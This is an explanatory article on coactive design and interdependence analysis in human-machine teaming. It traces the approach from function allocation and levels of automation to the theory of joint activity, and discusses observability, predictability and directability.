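# Coactive design and interdependence analysis as alternatives to dividing work between people and machines

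## Dividing work between people and machines, and the theory of joint activity

Coactive design is a method for designing systems in which people and machines work on the same task, such as a disaster-response robot and its operators. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and others developed it from 2010 on at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) and Delft University of Technology. The designer asks how each partner can support the other at each step of the work and records the answers in an interdependence analysis table. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the method.

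With most older methods, designers start by deciding which parts of a job a person should do and which a machine should do. Engineers and psychologists call this function allocation, and they have worked on it since at least the early 1950s. Coactive design arose in response to that work and still uses some of its tools, but its central idea comes from research on how people coordinate with each other, especially in conversation.

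### Dividing the work

In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board funded a study of the people in air traffic control. Ten psychologists wrote the report, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) wrote that any decision to build a piece of equipment depends on the question "What should men do and what should machines do?" They sketched four possible systems. In the first, machines do everything. In the second, machines run the traffic while people watch for faults. In the third, machines do most of the work and people perform a few critical functions. In the fourth, people stay in charge, with much better displays and computers to help them.

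To choose among such systems, Fitts and colleagues compared people with machines, and the comparison became famous as the Fitts list. They listed five human strengths. Human senses are extraordinarily sensitive (the eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night). People recognise things under changing conditions, as drivers know their own cars in any light, dusty or clean. They improvise, whereas a machine tries only the solutions its designer planned. They have judgment, which Fitts and colleagues traced largely to long-term memory. An experienced controller facing a new emergency, for example, can draw on similar past ones. People also reason inductively, from a mass of data to a new principle.

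Machines were also credited with five advantages. They respond faster and with more power. In one experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls after they saw their instruments. An automatic pilot would have reacted much sooner. Machines make fewer errors in routine work and never get bored. They compute better, can hold information briefly and then erase it completely, and can do many things at once, while a person thinking hard can attend to only one.

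Fitts and colleagues qualified their list, warning that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build and describing some of their own statements as little better than informed opinion. The warning was justified, since parts of the list are now out of date. Software, for example, routinely recognises a particular car from many angles.

The 1951 report already considered how a job affects the person doing it, as well as whether a person or a machine does it better. People who have to monitor a machine have nothing to do for long stretches, so they grow inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. The report therefore recommended the reverse, that machines monitor people, for instance by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. It also recommended that human jobs be active and interesting, because activity keeps people alert and in practice.

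A job has to be broken into parts before they can be assigned. Fitts and colleagues began by studying what the job has to accomplish and what the operators need to know and do. Hierarchical task analysis, which Johnson and colleagues credit to John Annett's 2003 account, is a systematic way to break a job down. The analyst divides the whole task into subtasks, divides those into smaller ones, and stops at a level of detail that suits the purpose.

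The task of landing an aircraft on instruments can be broken into a hierarchy of subtasks. "Land the aircraft" contains "stay on the approach path", which contains "compare course deviation with heading" and "decide which heading to fly". Subtasks this small can be moved from the pilot to another person or a machine. Fitts and colleagues described two ways to relieve a busy pilot of these last two. A radar operator on the ground can watch the aircraft's position and radio headings to the pilot, or an airborne computer can work out the corrections. Later variants of this kind of analysis record more about each subtask. Cognitive task analysis records the knowledge and reasoning that a subtask takes, and goal-directed task analysis records what the operator has to be aware of in the situation.

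The Fitts list treats a function as belonging to one side or the other. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank put a scale between the two. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, in jobs such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. A fully autonomous robot would have suited such work, but nobody at the time knew how to build one. They proposed supervisory control instead, in which a person gives tasks to a machine and then monitors it, along with ten levels of automation to describe how much the machine takes over. Later writers usually quote a condensed version, which runs from bottom to top and includes these steps:

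- Level 1: "The computer offers no assistance; the human must take all decisions and actions."
- Level 5: "The computer executes that suggestion if the human approves."
- Level 6: the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".
- Level 10: "The computer decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human."

The scale makes fine distinctions. The computer may choose and carry out the same action at levels 5 and 6, but at level 5 it waits for the person's approval, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time.

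Sheridan and Verplank's original scale was more detailed than the list. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) recount in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that it filled three pages, with one column for the human's functions, another for the computer's, and arrows between them. Someone has to get the options, select an action and start it, and the partners may also request options, approve an action or report what happened. At level 1 the person gets the options, selects the action and starts it. At higher levels the computer takes over more of these steps, and the arrows show where one side waits for the other. Sheridan and Verplank also limited the scale in its title to "a single elemental decisive step", so it was never meant to rate a whole robot or a whole job. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

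Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme in 2000 by splitting the work into four stages of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a system is described by four numbers instead of one. An air traffic system might collect radar data and calculate possible collisions with almost no human involvement, yet leave the controller to choose a remedy and give the order. The 2000 paper also proposed criteria for choosing the levels. The first are the effects on the operator, namely mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, and the loss of skills that go unused. The next are the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

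All of these schemes let a designer fix the division in advance, but the best worker for a task can change from one hour to the next. A robot that steers itself well down an empty corridor may need help in a crowded one, and an operator who could help may be busy. Adjustable autonomy changes the division while the system is running, and either the person or the machine may start the change. Gregory Dorais, one of the researchers who shaped the idea, described systems that work at "dynamically varying levels of independence, intelligence and control". Other researchers use the names sliding autonomy, adaptive automation and dynamic task allocation for much the same thing.

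Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "autonomy" in their 2011 article: self-sufficiency, the ability to do something without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A Roomba is self-sufficient because it vacuums a room by itself. Their example of a machine without self-directedness is the Mars Rover, which NASA engineers controlled tightly, whatever it could do. Adjustable autonomy mostly changes self-directedness, so the machine's abilities stay the same while its permission to use them grows or shrinks. Mixed-initiative interaction, a close relative, lets person and machine work in parallel, with either one taking up whichever part it does best, so they settle the division as they go.

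### Joint activity

The other line of research begins with people. Herbert Clark, who studied language use, set out a theory of joint activity in a 1996 book. One of his examples is a musician who plays a piece alone and then in a duet. The notes may be identical, but the musician is doing something different in the duet, because each player has to listen to, anticipate and adjust to the other. Clark's test for joint activity is that each party's actions depend on the other's.

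Conversation was his main case. Two people talking have to follow each other while they prepare their own replies, and work out whose turn it is without a script or a leader. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended his account to relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of high school football teams. They refined the test with a variation on the duet, in which two musicians play the same piece in different rooms and so are not playing a duet. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and staple the halves together are also working in parallel. Klein and colleagues looked at relay teams partly because conversation is a poor model for work that follows a plan or needs split-second timing.

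They found that the parties to a joint activity need to be able to predict and redirect each other, and need common ground, which is the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that bear on the task. Common ground lets people be brief. For example, a relay runner coming up behind a teammate calls out one word, and the teammate knows to reach back with an open palm for the baton.

It also lets people catch mistakes. In an operating room that Klein and colleagues describe, a senior anaesthetist came back to find the patient's heart racing and made a passing remark about it. From the resident's short reply, he understood that the heart had first slowed dangerously and that the treatment had caused the racing, though an outsider would not have followed the exchange.

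In Clark's account, common ground consists of what the parties bring with them (such as training, conventions and knowledge of each other's habits), what they have done together so far, and the present state of the work. Because the last two keep changing, Klein and colleagues treat common ground as a process of testing and repair that can fail if people neglect it. This process rests on what they call the Basic Compact, the parties' usually unspoken agreement to work together, adjust their own short-term goals when the shared work requires it, and give warning before dropping out.

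Their example, borrowed from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, is a drive home from a party in which Bob, who does not know the way, follows Alice's car. If Alice has agreed to this, she drives more slowly than she would alone, avoids complicated shortcuts, and signals before she leaves him. If they have no such agreement, one odd side street may convince Bob that she is lost, and he turns off while she circles back to look for him.

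Could a machine be a party to such an agreement? In the same year an overlapping group put the question to designers of automation. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, set out ten things that a machine would have to do:

1. Keep to a Basic Compact, which includes giving a signal when it can no longer do its part.
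2. Model what the other participants intend and whether they are in difficulty.
3. Behave predictably, and predict others reasonably well.
4. Accept direction, so that people can change its behaviour as conditions change.
5. Make its own status and intentions obvious.
6. Observe and interpret the signals that others give.
7. Negotiate goals when the situation changes.
8. Support planning as a collaboration in which every plan stays open to revision.
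9. Help to manage attention, by pointing people to what matters without flooding them.
10. Help to keep down the costs of coordination.

Some of these came from well-documented problems in aviation. Pilots using airliners' flight management systems sometimes wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. In a worse case, ice forms on a wing and the automation can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing, until it nears the limit of its authority and hands over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. Klein, Woods and colleagues observed that an alarm set at a fixed threshold does not solve this, because it will usually go off too early or too late.

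The ninth challenge also arises between people. During an Army exercise, a brigade commander saw an important event appear on the shared display. The display did not show whether a member of his staff had noticed it, so the commander had to do an aide's job and telephone him to make sure.

Some of the ten challenges conflict, as the article acknowledges. For example, a machine that adapts to its operator's habits can become harder for that operator to predict. The article argues from principles and cases like this one, and reports no experiment. According to the article, no automation existing or on the horizon in 2004 could enter fully into the compact people make with each other. It suggests that some machines might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking things literally and having a poor sense of what others are about to do.

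### How coactive design began

Feltovich and Bradshaw co-wrote both of those 2004 works, and Bradshaw's group had also spent years building systems with adjustable autonomy. From that experience, Johnson and colleagues report that the main difficulty was knowing what to adjust and when, and that it was hard to foresee how one change would affect the rest of the system.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010), from IHMC, Delft and Carnegie Mellon University's Silicon Valley campus, introduced coactive design in a conference paper, *Coactive Design: Why Interdependence Must Shape Autonomy*. Using Clark's example of a duet, they proposed designing around interdependence, the ways in which partners in a joint activity rely on each other. They chose the word "coactive" for its dictionary meanings, which include joint action, compulsion and, in ecology, the mutual effects of organisms that live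 together. These meanings fit joint work because partners constrain each other as well as help.

Johnson and colleagues also found a precedent in robotics. Terrence Fong's collaborative control (2001) let a robot ask its operator questions while it drove, so that the person could help it perceive and interpret what lay ahead. The robot could continue without an answer, but it did better with one. Johnson and colleagues called this a first step because the person and the machine took part in the same action at the same time, and they extended the idea to include machines helping people.

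They also limited the approach to machines in demanding roles, as carers or co-workers. It was not meant for the remotely operated robots of the day or for machines still struggling with basic autonomy, because a partner that can do almost nothing alone is a burden on its team.

The group took four years to turn the idea into a method. In 2011 it published *The fundamental principle of coactive design* and the magazine article on cooperative robotics, which contrasted the approach with the ten levels of automation. Robert Hoffman of IHMC, who had also co-written the ten challenges, joined them for the article. The 2010 paper had listed three rather abstract requirements for a machine partner: awareness of interdependence, consideration for it, and the capability to support it. By 2014 the requirements had become observability, predictability and directability, which a designer can more easily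 turn into displays and controls.

Observability, predictability and directability can be traced to earlier work. Predictability and directability are the third and fourth of the ten challenges, and Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already asked for observability and directability in any automated partner. The 2014 article added a step-by-step procedure and a first large trial of it in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, where 26 teams from eight countries competed on three tasks.

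## What interdependence means

Researchers in several fields had written about interdependence for decades before coactive design. They often left it undefined, and some used it as another word for dependence. Johnson and colleagues distinguished the two terms in their 2014 article, starting from what a single machine can do and working up to the relationships between partners. They acknowledged that others may use the terms differently.

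### Capacity and dependence

Capacity is everything an entity must itself have to do an activity competently and alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that fetches a can of soda. The robot needs the skills to plan a route to the refrigerator, avoid obstacles, open the door and pick up the can. It must also know where it is, where the refrigerator is and what the right can looks like. Even with these skills and this knowledge, it lacks the capacity if its battery will run out on the way, or if someone wants the can within 30 seconds and it moves too slowly.

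An entity is dependent when it lacks some capacity that an activity requires in a given context, and independent when it has everything required. The same machine can be independent at one task and dependent at a slightly different one, so almost any machine looks fully autonomous if the designer defines its task narrowly enough. In their 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues gave the example of the driverless cars in DARPA's Urban Challenge. Even a car that found its way around the set course unaided, as the challenge required, could not have gone to a shop and bought groceries. Some entrants could follow a road but could not cope with traffic, so they were independent on an empty road but not on the full course.

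Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, put a number on a robot's need for help. They take every sequence of events that a robot's program can produce from its possible starting points within a time limit, and call this set its behaviour potential (BP). The sequences that reach the goal make up its success potential (SP). Fulfilment is the ratio of the two:

fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

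A robot with a fulfilment of 1 always succeeds alone. In one simulation, a robot had to cross a grid with narrow passages from one corner to the opposite one. When it moved in the intended direction only 40% of the time and had 40 steps, it failed to reach the goal in all 50 runs, so its fulfilment was 0. When it moved as intended 90% of the time and had 60 steps, it succeeded in all 50 runs. Goodrich and colleagues also changed how the robot's planner weighed distant rewards, so the two cases differed in the robot's program as well as its surroundings. A high score does not mean that a machine can do much, since a thermostat that only has to keep a room cool scores 1.

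### Why a relationship is needed

Dependence, defined this way, involves only one party. A robot that cannot open doors is dependent whether or not anyone is around to open them. Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. These dependencies can be gaps like the robot's or merely opportunities to do better.

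Johnson and colleagues took the emphasis on relationships partly from the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, who wrote in 1959 that two people in a relationship each have some power over the other, which limits how freely either can use it. They found this useful but too narrow, because it describes only one way people rely on each other. Their own account includes both a reason for the relationship and a remedy. The reason may be a missing capacity or a rule about who may do what. The remedy is whatever mechanism the designer provides, such as a display or a way to send a warning.

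A remedy for a missing ability can create further work. A guide dog makes up for a blind person's lack of sight, but the person then has to control where the dog goes. Johnson and colleagues call this cascading, because each remedy may create a dependency that calls for another relationship. The same thing happened with Fong's robot, which asked its operator whether it could drive past an obstacle. The operator could supply judgment that the robot lacked, but only after seeing the obstacle, so the robot had to send a picture and give the operator time to reply.

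Johnson and colleagues illustrate a complementary relationship with an engine pulling a cargo car. The car needs the engine to move, but the engine also needs the car to hold the cargo. The coupling has to fit at both ends, and both vehicles have to bear the load. If there were no cargo to move, the engine could leave without the car. Johnson and colleagues conclude that interdependence makes sense only within a joint activity, and that each side must have a part that matches the other's. For example, they write in their 2010 paper that a person can help a robot navigate only if the robot's navigation program accepts outside guidance.

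Johnson and colleagues reject the common dictionary definition of interdependence, mutual dependence, as too simple for people and machines that work together, though they say little about why. Mutual dependence would mean that each party lacks something the other has. That describes an engine and its car, but it would also describe an engine and a car on separate tracks that never meet. The definition leaves out two people who could each do a job alone but do it better together, and a machine that has every necessary ability but must wait for someone's permission.

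### Hard and soft interdependence

Interdependence is hard when the work cannot be done without the other party, as with the engine and the car. It is soft when the work could be done without help but would go better with it. Soft interdependence comes from noticing a chance to be more effective, more efficient or more robust. It often takes the form of small remarks, and Johnson and colleagues list "I'm running late", "Watch your step", "It has started to rain", and an offer to pick up someone's prescription on the way past the drug store. Someone who is told it is raining could have gone out without knowing, but may now take a coat.

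The difference between hard and soft constraints also applies to machines. In the 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues redrew the sixth of Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation, in which a computer chooses an action and a person can stop it. They marked the person's approval as a hard constraint because it determines whether the action happens. They marked the person's request for a report afterwards as soft because the action is complete whether or not anyone asks for one.

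Their 2010 paper applied the same distinction to objects. A robot entering a room with one door has a hard dependence on that door, and if there are two doors it has a soft dependence on each. It still has to use one of them, so whether a dependence is hard or soft can change with whether the analyst lists "a door", which is required, or "the left door", which is optional.

Johnson and colleagues report observing that how well a team handles soft interdependence often separates great teams from good ones, but they do not measure this in the 2014 article. Their definitions also do not fit together well. They define dependence as the lack of a required capacity, yet they say that soft interdependence does not come from any such lack and still describe it as managing "dependencies". Their account of soft interdependence works only if a dependency can be any need or opportunity that another party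 could meet, which is broader than their definition of dependence, and they do not comment on the difference.

### Older accounts of interdependence

In 1967 the organisation theorist James Thompson described three types of interdependence, which Johnson and colleagues summarised in their 2010 paper. In pooled interdependence, each unit contributes a separate part to the whole and the whole supports each unit, as with shops in the same chain. In sequential interdependence, one unit needs another's output, as on an assembly line. In reciprocal interdependence, each needs the other's output. Johnson and colleagues rated sequential and reciprocal interdependence as high, and pooled interdependence as low because each contribution helps but is not essential.

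All three types concern what one unit produces for another. Telling a colleague that a job is behind schedule produces nothing in this sense, but the colleague may change plans because of it. Johnson and colleagues called this supportive interdependence and found they could not rank it as low or high in general, because a remark about the weather, for example, may be trivial on one day and save an expedition on another. The 2014 article uses the term soft interdependence for mostly the same idea.

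Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston reviewed research on coordination in several fields in 1994 and defined it as "managing dependencies between activities". Their dependencies include two activities that need the same tool, two that must happen at the same time, and one that produces what another uses. Johnson and colleagues argued that two basic kinds, resource and temporal, can express the whole list. Suppose that activity B makes a part x, which activity A then uses. If A₀ is the start of A and Bₙ is the end of B, the two dependencies are:

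B → x → A and Bₙ → A₀

Activity A requires a part that activity B makes, so A cannot start until B has finished. If someone has to deliver the part, the delivery is a third activity that must finish before A starts.

Johnson and colleagues thought the list should also include soft dependencies and monitoring dependencies. When one activity waits for another, somebody has to find out when the wait is over. A person waiting for an elevator can watch the doors or listen for a bell, but listening works only if the elevator has a bell. A machine that others wait for may therefore have to signal its progress, even if doing so doesn't help with its own part of the job.

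The 2014 definition kept Malone and Crowston's idea that the purpose of coordination is to manage dependencies. Its main change was to describe relationships between the parties doing the work rather than between activities. If one person makes a part and then uses it, the activities still depend on each other, but the person has no partner to rely on. If a robot makes the part and a person uses it, the same two activities require a handover, and probably some way for the person to tell whether the part is ready.

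### Interdependence and the two senses of autonomy

Autonomy can mean self-sufficiency, which is the capacity to do a task, or self-directedness, which depends on the rules about what a machine may do. In 2010, Johnson and colleagues drew these as separate axes, because a machine can have the ability to do something without the authority, or the reverse. They then added a third axis for how well a machine supports interdependence, which covers both how well it helps those who depend on it and how well it handles its own dependence on others.

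A machine can therefore score highly on both kinds of autonomy and still be a bad partner. Johnson and colleagues compared it to a person who can do everything alone but has no skill at working with others, and who would be "a useless pariah in ordinary society". They described development as a progression from dependence through independence to interdependence. Their 2011 article cites Stephen Covey's self-help book *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective People* for the view that independence is not the highest human achievement.

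Johnson and colleagues' main engineering example is the drone. Engineers first worked on stable flight, then on how much a drone should do without an operator's approval, and would next have to make several drones work as a team with their operators. Johnson and colleagues called this a natural path for any sophisticated automation. That is a broad claim to base on one technology, especially since the last step came from a military forecast.

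### Permission, small favours and parallel work

A machine that can do an entire job but must wait for a person's approval is harder to classify. The 2011 article by Johnson and colleagues describes such a machine as fully self-sufficient but not self-directed, and lists approval among the things the computer "depends on the human for". Under the definitions they adopted in 2014, the machine is independent because it lacks no capacity, but it is also interdependent with the person because permission is one of the rules that govern their relationship. Johnson and colleagues accept that people ordinarily use "depend" for both situations.

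Johnson and colleagues do not say in their 2014 article whether the need for permission is hard or soft interdependence. Permission is required, which makes the interdependence hard, but they usually explain hard interdependence by a missing capacity, and here none is missing. The difference matters in practice because engineers can remove a gap in capacity by improving the machine, but the need for permission remains until someone with the authority drops it.

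Soft interdependence raises the opposite worry, that the concept excludes nothing. Someone writing a letter alone could always use a comment from a friend, so perhaps every task is joint. But Johnson and colleagues' method has a rating for cases where a partner can offer no useful help. In the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a network delay of at least half a second meant the operator could do little to help the simulated robot keep its balance while it walked. Johnson and colleagues also confine interdependence to joint activity, which would rule out the letter.

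The second limit is partly circular, since Johnson and colleagues also say that the parties to a joint activity are interdependent. Clark's test, which is whether each party's actions actually depend on the other's, avoids this problem. By that test, a friend who might have commented but never did was not part of the activity. Johnson and colleagues do not say when an unused opportunity counts as interdependence. This matters less to a designer, who uses the analysis to list possible relationships and choose which to support, than to anyone who wants to use the concept to describe how a team is working.

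The choice also has drawbacks. Goodrich and colleagues point out that a person who helps a robot has less attention for other work, so the robot's success potential may grow while the person's shrinks. They illustrate this with two hypothetical cases. In the first, the robot can already do everything alone, so the pair does best without the person's help. In the second, the robot sometimes fails, and help can be worth the attention it takes. The robot then does best when it asks before acting, but the pair does best when the robot acts first and then reports, because this takes less of the person's time.

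The line between parallel and joint work is less settled. Klein and colleagues classed their two researchers with the stapled paper as working in parallel. Thompson would call this pooled interdependence, which Johnson and colleagues accept in their 2010 paper as a real but low form of interdependence. They never reconcile the two views.

Robots that get in each other's way are another awkward case. Goodrich and colleagues cite research by Dylan Shell and Maja Matarić on robots that search for pucks separately and carry them to a common home area. The robots crowd together near it, and adding more can slow the whole group down. Malone and Crowston would recognise the space around the home area as a shared resource. Each robot's movements also affect the others', so the group comes close to passing Clark's test. But the 2014 definition covers only relationships that the parties rely on, and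 no robot relies on being blocked. The definition includes the crowding only if the designer treats collecting pucks as one joint activity and adds a way of taking turns.

Johnson and colleagues also changed their wording on whether the influence must run both ways. In 2010 they wrote that what one party does depends on what another does, "and usually vice-versa". The 2014 article drops "usually". A worker who relies on notes left by the previous shift but cannot affect anyone on that shift fits the 2010 wording better.

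## Observability, predictability and directability

Partners in a joint activity have to follow and influence each other in addition to doing the task, as the musicians in Clark's duet do. Johnson and colleagues derive three design requirements from this extra work: observability, predictability and directability. All three apply to both the person and the machine.

A party is observable when its partners can see the relevant parts of its status and of its knowledge about the team, the task and the surroundings. Observability also includes being able to notice and interpret partners' signals. A warehouse robot that displays its battery level and planned route makes itself observable, but it would also need to detect when a worker has stepped into the aisle or stopped watching the screen. Johnson and colleagues count managing attention as part of observability, since signals help only if partners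 notice them.

Predictability means that others can reasonably rely on a party's actions when they decide what to do. In return, that party has to take its partners' actions into account. If the warehouse robot always gives way at crossings, workers can walk across without stopping, but the robot has to expect them to and slow down in time. The partners can agree in advance how they will act, or each can have a model of the other. The model may be as simple as a coloured symbol that an operator learned to read in training.

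Directability is the ability to direct a partner's behaviour and to accept direction. Direction includes orders, task assignments, suggestions, and information, such as a warning, that someone gives because it will probably change what the partner does. A robot that asks a person to open a blocked door is directing that person. In their ten challenges of 2004, Klein, Woods and colleagues asked only that machines accept direction. Johnson and colleagues added that machines should also be able to direct people.

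Johnson and colleagues argue that other researchers met the same three problems under different names. In a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, scientists worked remotely with a robot in a desert. They could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to sort out ambiguous problems. They were puzzled by some of its decisions, and they had no authority over certain actions that only the robot could perform. Johnson and colleagues match these complaints to observability, predictability and directability, respectively. The match with predictability is loose, because an explanation of why a robot did something may not help to predict its next move.

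### The coactive system model

The model behind these requirements extends Fong's model of collaborative control. Fong's diagram shows a robot with separate components for perception and cognition. A user interface passes information from these components to a person, and arrows show the person's input going back to them. The arrows are dashed because this help is optional. Fong called it "closing the loop" when the person made a decision for the robot, whether perceptual ("Are these rocks?") or cognitive ("Can I drive through?").

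Fong could show this kind of help only because his diagram included the robot's inner workings. If he had drawn the robot as a single closed box, the diagram could have shown a person giving it a destination or taking over the driving, but not a person who only helps it recognise rocks.

Johnson and colleagues' diagram also shows the person's inner processes, with arrows in both directions, so the machine can close the loop for the person too. For example, a program might point out a crack that an inspector missed in a photograph. The person can also sense and act on the surroundings without going through the robot.

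In the coactive system model, people and machines can help each other with any process, including sensing and acting. Someone who mentions seeing the book you want in a local shop has done some sensing for you, and someone who holds a door open has done some acting. Help with one process can affect another, as when a new observation changes a plan or stops an action, so the model has no fixed order of steps.

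In their diagram of a person working with a robot, Johnson and colleagues placed a layer containing observability, predictability and directability between the two partners. They call this layer an interface, meaning any boundary between systems and not only a screen. Its arrows do not lead to any particular component, because a property such as observability may support interpretation, planning or decision making. The diagram shows the robot running a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and the person forming intentions from beliefs and desires, but a designer could replace either example without changing the layer.

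The layer separates teamwork from the task itself. It also sets requirements for the engineers who build the operator's screen and those who write the robot's control software, two groups that often work apart. Slides by IHMC (2017) list the three properties and identify both fields as where the work has to be done.

The separation has limits, because what the layer can convey depends on the partners' internal workings. A robot whose controller turns camera images straight into motor commands has no plan to display, however good the screen is. The model helps a designer see where support could be added, but it does not predict how much a particular piece of support will help.

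### Neighbouring ideas

Transparency is the concept closest to observability, and some writers use one to define the other. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, published the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) for engineers who build automated partners. It defines observability as "appropriate transparency" into what the partner is doing relative to the progress of the task. In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, transparency means the ability of autonomous agents to make people aware of their goals, actions, reasoning and expectations of future states. This definition also covers part of predictability. However, transparency in this sense runs only from the machine to the person, so a machine could be completely transparent to its operator and still be unable to tell whether the operator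 is at the desk.

Explainability is the ability to give reasons for an action or a recommendation. An observable robot may show that it has stopped and that its left camera is off without giving a reason for either. McDermott and colleagues' definition of observability overlaps with explainability, because they call a system observable when it gives the needed insight into the sources and calculations behind its recommendations. Under coactive design's definition of observability, reasons matter when they are pertinent to the partner's work.

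In 2013 Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion, which matches an observer's expectations, from legible motion, which lets the observer infer the robot's goal. Suppose two mugs stand side by side and a robot arm reaches for the left one. An observer who knows the goal expects a straight path, but one who doesn't can tell sooner which mug the arm is reaching for if it first swings out to the left. For simplicity, Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" to cover both predictability and legibility. A designer who follows them has a shorter list, but may overlook that the two can conflict, as they do with the mugs.

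In coactive design, directability includes influence from the machine as well as command. McDermott and colleagues define it only as people's ability to redirect an automated partner's resources, activities and priorities. They reason that people are ultimately accountable for the system's performance and so must be able to stop a process or take manual control. They also want machines to draw people's attention to critical cues and report obstacles, but they list this separately as "directing attention". The two approaches therefore require mostly the same things of a machine. Using separate names avoids suggesting that a machine's warning and a person's veto carry equal authority.

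Observability, predictability and directability are properties of partners and the relationship between them, whereas situation awareness is a state of mind. In Mica Endsley's standard account, situation awareness means perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Observability helps with perceiving and understanding, and predictability with projecting. Directability has no equivalent in this account, since a pilot can be fully aware of an aircraft that no longer responds to the controls. Johnson and colleagues add that in joint activity each party has to know about the situation surrounding them all as well as its own. They propose that how the parties rely on each other determines which parts of that wider situation belong in their common ground.

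Two longer lists cover similar matters. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, summarise eight characteristics of a good partner that Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson described in a handbook chapter. MITRE's guide has ten themes, drawn from a survey of published research. The closest matches are roughly these:

| Coactive design | Bradshaw's eight characteristics | MITRE's ten themes |
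|---|---|---|
| Observability | Observability, monitorability | Observability, information presentation |
| Predictability | Reliability | Predictability |
| Directability | Directability | Directability, directing attention |
| No single match | Communicativeness, self-assessment, selectivity, coordination | Exploring the solution space, adaptability, calibrated trust, common ground, design process |

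Monitorability means that others can judge the partner's progress and learn of possible trouble. Self-assessment means knowing one's own limits, and selectivity means concentrating on what is most important. "Exploring the solution space" means that the machine generates several distinct courses of action and helps people compare them. MITRE's last theme, design process, is advice to engineers rather than a property of a machine.

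### Are the three necessary, sufficient and independent?

In a 2018 article, *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools*, Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich called the three properties necessary. For directability, this is true almost by definition. By Clark's test, the parties to a joint activity always influence each other, and directability includes influence as slight as a warning.

The claim is weaker for individual relationships. Someone who hears from a colleague that it has started to rain does not need to direct the colleague. The method allows for this because the designer works out the requirements separately for each relationship.

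Some practical evidence that all three matter comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge. The IHMC team recorded a successful grasp of a hose as a script that the simulated robot could replay. The operator could not check or change the replay, and after many failures the team let the operator step through the script and see each action in advance. This made the replay observable and predictable, but a badly placed hand still meant aborting and writing a new script. The team was satisfied only once the operator could also modify, repeat or skip a step. Johnson and colleagues describe the history of one subtask and did not compare the versions in an experiment, but their account suggests that directability added something the other two could not.

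Trust and explainability are the most obvious omissions, but Johnson and his co-authors regard both as derived from observability, predictability and directability. This is plausible for much of what people want from trust and explanations. Operators have good grounds for trusting a machine if they have watched it, seen it behave as expected and been able to correct it. An explanation often helps because it lets the operator predict the machine or decide when to step in. But explanations also matter to people outside the joint activity, such as an accident investigator who will never work with the machine.

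Observability, predictability and directability were never meant to describe a good partner completely, because coactive design treats ability separately, as capacity. A chess partner who announces bad moves, makes them as promised and accepts every correction has all three properties but is still a poor partner.

Willingness to help is harder to explain in terms of observability, predictability and directability. Suppose Alice, leading Bob home from the party, will do whatever he asks by telephone but will never slow down unasked. Bob can see her car, predict her driving and direct her, yet he has to do all the work of keeping them together. Johnson and colleagues could reply that predictability also requires Alice to take Bob's actions into account, but a chess opponent does that too. Alice lacks the commitment to adjust for Bob's sake, which Klein and colleagues include in the Basic Compact.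 Johnson and colleagues mention such agreements as one way to achieve predictability, but Bob could predict an uncooperative Alice without one. The designer of a machine has to supply this commitment by programming the machine to help.

Observability, predictability and directability overlap. McDermott and colleagues define predictability as a forward-looking extension of observability. A low-battery lamp provides observability because it shows the robot's status. It also provides directability if the designer expects it to make the operator fetch the robot.

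Good prediction also reduces the need to observe. A relay runner who knows when the baton will arrive can reach back without looking, and an operator who can predict a robot well can check on it less often. The operator still has to observe enough to notice when a prediction fails. Observation can replace prediction only if there is time to react. In the Virtual Robotics Challenge, the network delay left operators too little time to react when the robot lost its balance.

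Directability usually depends on observability and predictability. A stop button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Designers can ask about each property separately, but changing one often affects how much of the others a system needs.

### How much support is enough

Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough of the three properties for the relationships they have decided to support, rather than to maximise or minimise them. They warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. People and machines also have limited capacity to communicate and absorb information. *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* therefore argues that the complexity of the environment limits how well transparency strategies can work. For example, a display that works well in quiet periods may be useless during busy ones.

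More predictability and directability can also do harm. A perfectly predictable robot might never adapt to the unexpected, and adaptability is one of MITRE's themes. A robot that instantly obeyed every input would also obey mistaken ones.

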